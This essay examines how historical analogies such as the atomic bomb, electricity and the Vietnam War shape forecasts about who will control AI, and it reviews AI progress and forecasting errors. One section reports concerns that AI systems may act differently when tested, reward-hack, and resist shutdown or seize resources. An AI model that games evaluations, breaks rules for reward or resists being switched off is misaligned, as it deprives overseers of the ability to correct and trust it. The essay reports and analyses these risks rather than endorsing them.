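Adding cases also helps little if an author picks the ones that fit the argument, a fault critics find in Allison's list of rivalries. Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024) argues that democratic societies can steer AI, and relies on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. *Silicon Sovereigns* calls these curious examples, since private interests now drive space exploration and the internet's openness also helped surveillance spread. It suggests weapons of mass destruction and public utilities as better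 examples of control and shared benefit. But those are also successes, and learning how often democracies manage to steer a technology would require listing the technologies before looking up the outcomes.

Cases can also influence one another, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied their customs from a neighbour. The same problem affects the plans to put aircraft and atomic energy under international control, both of which failed in the 1940s. British and American internationalists promoted both plans, with similar hopes for government by technical experts.

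A forecaster also has to decide which reference class AI belongs to. *Engines of power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, objects that much research on military innovation treats AI as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, when electricity is a closer match. The choice greatly affects the forecast, because the American government owned the atomic bomb from the start but left most of the electricity supply to private companies under public regulation. Choosing electricity still doesn't settle the forecast, since Britain nationalised its supply in 1948 and privatised it from 1990. A forecaster who tries several reference classes and publishes the result from only one can get almost any answer, so it is better to publish all the results.

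### How policymakers choose comparisons

Governments make the same mistakes with more at stake. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to send large forces to Vietnam in 1965. He found that leaders use analogies to work out what kind of problem they face, how high the stakes are and what to do. They then use the same analogies to judge whether a policy will succeed, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong.

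In 1965, American officials' favourite comparison for Vietnam was the Korean War. It led them to see a Communist state's attack on its neighbour that American troops could stop, and to fear that China would intervene if the United States went too far. Khong thinks this explains why President Johnson escalated gradually rather than withdrawing or attacking North Vietnam with full force.

Khong used psychology to explain why leaders often choose historical comparisons badly. They tend to pick events that they remember well and that look similar on the surface, and then fit new information to the comparison. For example, US officials kept comparing Vietnam with Korea even after George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out in 1964 that South Vietnam had no stable government, that the United States had no UN mandate there, and that the enemy was fighting a guerrilla war.

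Khong argued that leaders don't just use analogies to sell policies they have already chosen, because officials relied on the same analogies in private. According to American Affairs, he believes analogies can matter more than ideology, domestic politics or rivalry between departments. He also examined Deng Xiaoping's comparison of the 1989 Tiananmen protests with the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s. Deng concluded that the protests could bring down the regime, which in his mind justified suppressing them violently.

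An analogy that is a poor guide to AI can still help predict what governments will do about it. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. Officials who think of AI as a bomb are more likely to build secret projects and suspect their rivals of doing the same, even if electricity is the better comparison.

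### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials to use history more carefully. Their *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends separating what is known from what is unclear or presumed, and then listing the likenesses and differences between past and present. In one of their examples, Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy in 1965 compared the American position in Vietnam with the French position in 1954, when France was about to lose. Neustadt and May thought he should have used 1950 or 1951, when France, like the United States in 1965, had yet to commit its largest forces.

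A comparison between AI and the atomic bomb also needs a specific date and question. The works in Hatz's review range from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the arms treaties of the Cold War. The table uses late 1945 and the question of whether one government will own the strongest AI.

| Feature | Atomic bomb, late 1945 | AI, late 2026 | Alike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military value | Could destroy a city | Can find flaws in important software | Partly |
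| Scarce physical input | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Yes |
| Basic science | Published before the war | Largely published | Yes |
| Owner | The US government | Private companies | No |
| Making another | Needs more uranium or plutonium | Copying a file | No |
| Ordinary customers | None | Businesses and households | No |
| Proof of danger | Two destroyed cities | Incidents and disputed forecasts | No |

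The similarities between AI and nuclear weapons suggest that governments will want control, restrict the scarce input and face rivals who understand the science. The differences mostly concern ownership. A government would have to take AI from companies and their customers, without the public fear that followed Hiroshima, and a thief could steal the finished product as well as the design. The comparison therefore supports a forecast of rivalry and export controls much better than one of a government monopoly. The idea that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon is a presumption, since nobody has built it.

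Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new facts would change a decision. They took this from the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. An adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked beforehand what evidence would make them change course. Someone who expects a government monopoly on AI could say, for example, that they would drop that prediction if companies were still releasing their best models without permission in 2029.

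Carefully listing the likenesses between a past case and the present does not show which past case to choose. The American Affairs essay applies this method to the rivalry between Britain and the United States from 1901 to 1910, which ended peacefully, and finds that competition then, as between America and China now, was more economic than military. A similar list for Britain's rivalry with Germany in the same decade, which ended in war, would suggest a more pessimistic forecast.

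### What nuclear history is good for

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language studies that joined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", then followed up their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear history, examined a nuclear case or theory rather than just mentioning the analogy, and made recommendations. The 43 works she kept deal with the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety rules within countries. This selection favours people who find the comparison useful, since someone who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI is unlikely to write a study drawing lessons from it.

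Hatz argues that the comparison can be valuable even where the technologies differ, partly because it supplies concepts. Stafford and colleagues (2022), for example, combined the security dilemma with features of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The comparison also supplies warnings. Toby Ord (2022) studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not keep rivals far behind. A leading AI project should therefore not leave safety work until just before it builds its most powerful system, when there would be little time for it.

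Nuclear history can also make bold proposals respectable. Governments once discussed giving the bomb to an international authority, so Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) can propose a treaty they call "NPT+" without sounding absurd. Under the treaty, a few states would hold advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits.

None of this shows what will happen. The security dilemma can describe the rivalry between Washington and Beijing without predicting how it will end, and governments may again discuss a bold proposal and reject it. For a historical warning to apply, the past and present cases must be more alike than Hatz's argument suggests. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid treaties that preserve one country's lead only if Beijing would see such a treaty as Moscow did, and predicting that requires evidence about China.

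### Competition and choice

Some forecasts depend less on any single case than on the claim that competition eventually forces societies to adopt whatever works. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) examines when this is true. Societies try different technologies and institutions, some of which bring more wealth or military strength. Societies without these lose wars, fall behind economically or copy their rivals. After many rounds of competition, the surviving societies have much in common, whatever their people wanted. Over shorter periods, or within one country, people have more choice, because less competitive choices have not yet led to defeat or decline. Dafoe therefore thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, on different scales.

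Japan's rulers, for example, restricted gun-making and most foreign contact from the seventeenth century. This did them little harm for about two hundred years because nobody attacked. Japan gave up this policy after American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that it open its ports. Within about twenty years, it had a new government, a conscript army and its first railway.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly found that, across many countries over the past two centuries, states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among them. The paper attributes this to fear of attack or coercion. This is evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but it doesn't show that competition produces one best form of government.

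The short run may matter more for AI. Qin needed more than two centuries to eliminate its rivals, and no great power is likely to disappear because it chose the wrong AI policy in 2027. But a company that holds back can lose customers within months. So competition may shape AI products well before it shapes states, while officials and voters still have real choices about who controls the companies. Those choices could last a very long time if the first state with superintelligence became too strong for anyone to compete with, because selection would stop without competitors.

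### A technology that can act

No gun or power station has ever pursued a goal of its own. Rendall and colleagues regard losing a race and provoking a war as familiar dangers of arms races, but they consider loss of control over the AI new. Trainers reward a system's behaviour without knowing which goal produced it, and goals that produce the same good behaviour during training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Testing may not reveal the problem, because advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently. More resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would prevent it from doing so, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to resist its owners.

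People still disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. There is already evidence that AI agents knowingly break rules to get a reward. Some of it comes from investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved the company Hugging Face and OpenAI's agents, which were far from superintelligent.

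In the closest precedents, rulers lost control of people they relied on for force. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys, known as Mamluks, and trained them as elite soldiers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power, and they ruled until 1517. But the Mamluks could not copy themselves, and they wanted things any ruler of the time would have understood, such as land, money and office.

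Loss of control over AI would undermine much of what we infer from the history of rival states. Theories of preventive war and first-mover advantage assume that a state that gains a weapon can use it. But a government that won the race to superintelligence might lose control of the AI and its own power to govern. Some concepts might still apply, such as the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible one between people and AI, in which people consider shutting a system down, the system expects this, and each has a reason to act first.

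They also warn that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, much as eight decades without nuclear war have encouraged them to assume that deterrence will always work. This is the same mistake Morris's turkey made when it took past safety as proof of future safety.

### How fast AI is changing

Past technologies gave governments decades to respond. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task that an AI model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. They estimate that the length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The superpowers spent about three years negotiating the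 Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva, and in three years at that rate the length would grow about a thousandfold.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year but was not confident about this.

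Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too high: the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

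AI does worse on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in a real workplace, and that the gap is growing.

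Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support this. In October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they succeeded about half the time on tasks roughly a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. But they completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, whereas in March they had completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The length of task they could do at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, and the figures suggest it rose roughly fourfold, about what METR's doubling time implies. For tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time, however, Naam finds much slower growth than METR's chart predicts.

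### Institutions as a brake

Better AI changes a society only when people and organisations use it differently. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take these bottlenecks, and the missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously. They criticise many AI company leaders for taking only the potential seriously and assuming that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks.

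An AI might design a promising heart drug in a day, but finding out whether patients live longer over five years would still take five years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it also calls "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

This is also an inference from history, and it works better in some places than in others. Hospitals and courts can hold AI back because nobody may bypass them. An AI company doesn't need permission from such institutions to use AI in its own laboratory, where faster research could give one country a military lead before most workplaces had changed. Slow institutions also slow the people who govern AI. If a ministry needs five years to reorganise its work around AI, it may need as long to learn how to inspect an AI developer. Kapoor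 and colleagues don't treat delay as a safeguard in itself, and they want serious reform of institutions and more attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when prevention fails.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that AI models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test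 of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

Even people who study AI progress for a living were surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes predictions from January 2026 about software engineering that looked much too conservative within weeks. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic.

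Superforecasters usually start from base rates, so their errors are a reason not to assume that AI will advance at the pace of earlier technologies. But the errors are not independent, because one burst of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. They also don't show that forecasts of faster progress are always more accurate. Naam finds that *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimated what AI could do in real research.

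The errors on revenue and mathematics are also weak evidence about who will control AI, because a forecaster can predict the technology correctly and still misjudge how governments will respond to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner was right to expect very fast progress, but there is still no public sign of the government AGI project he predicted.
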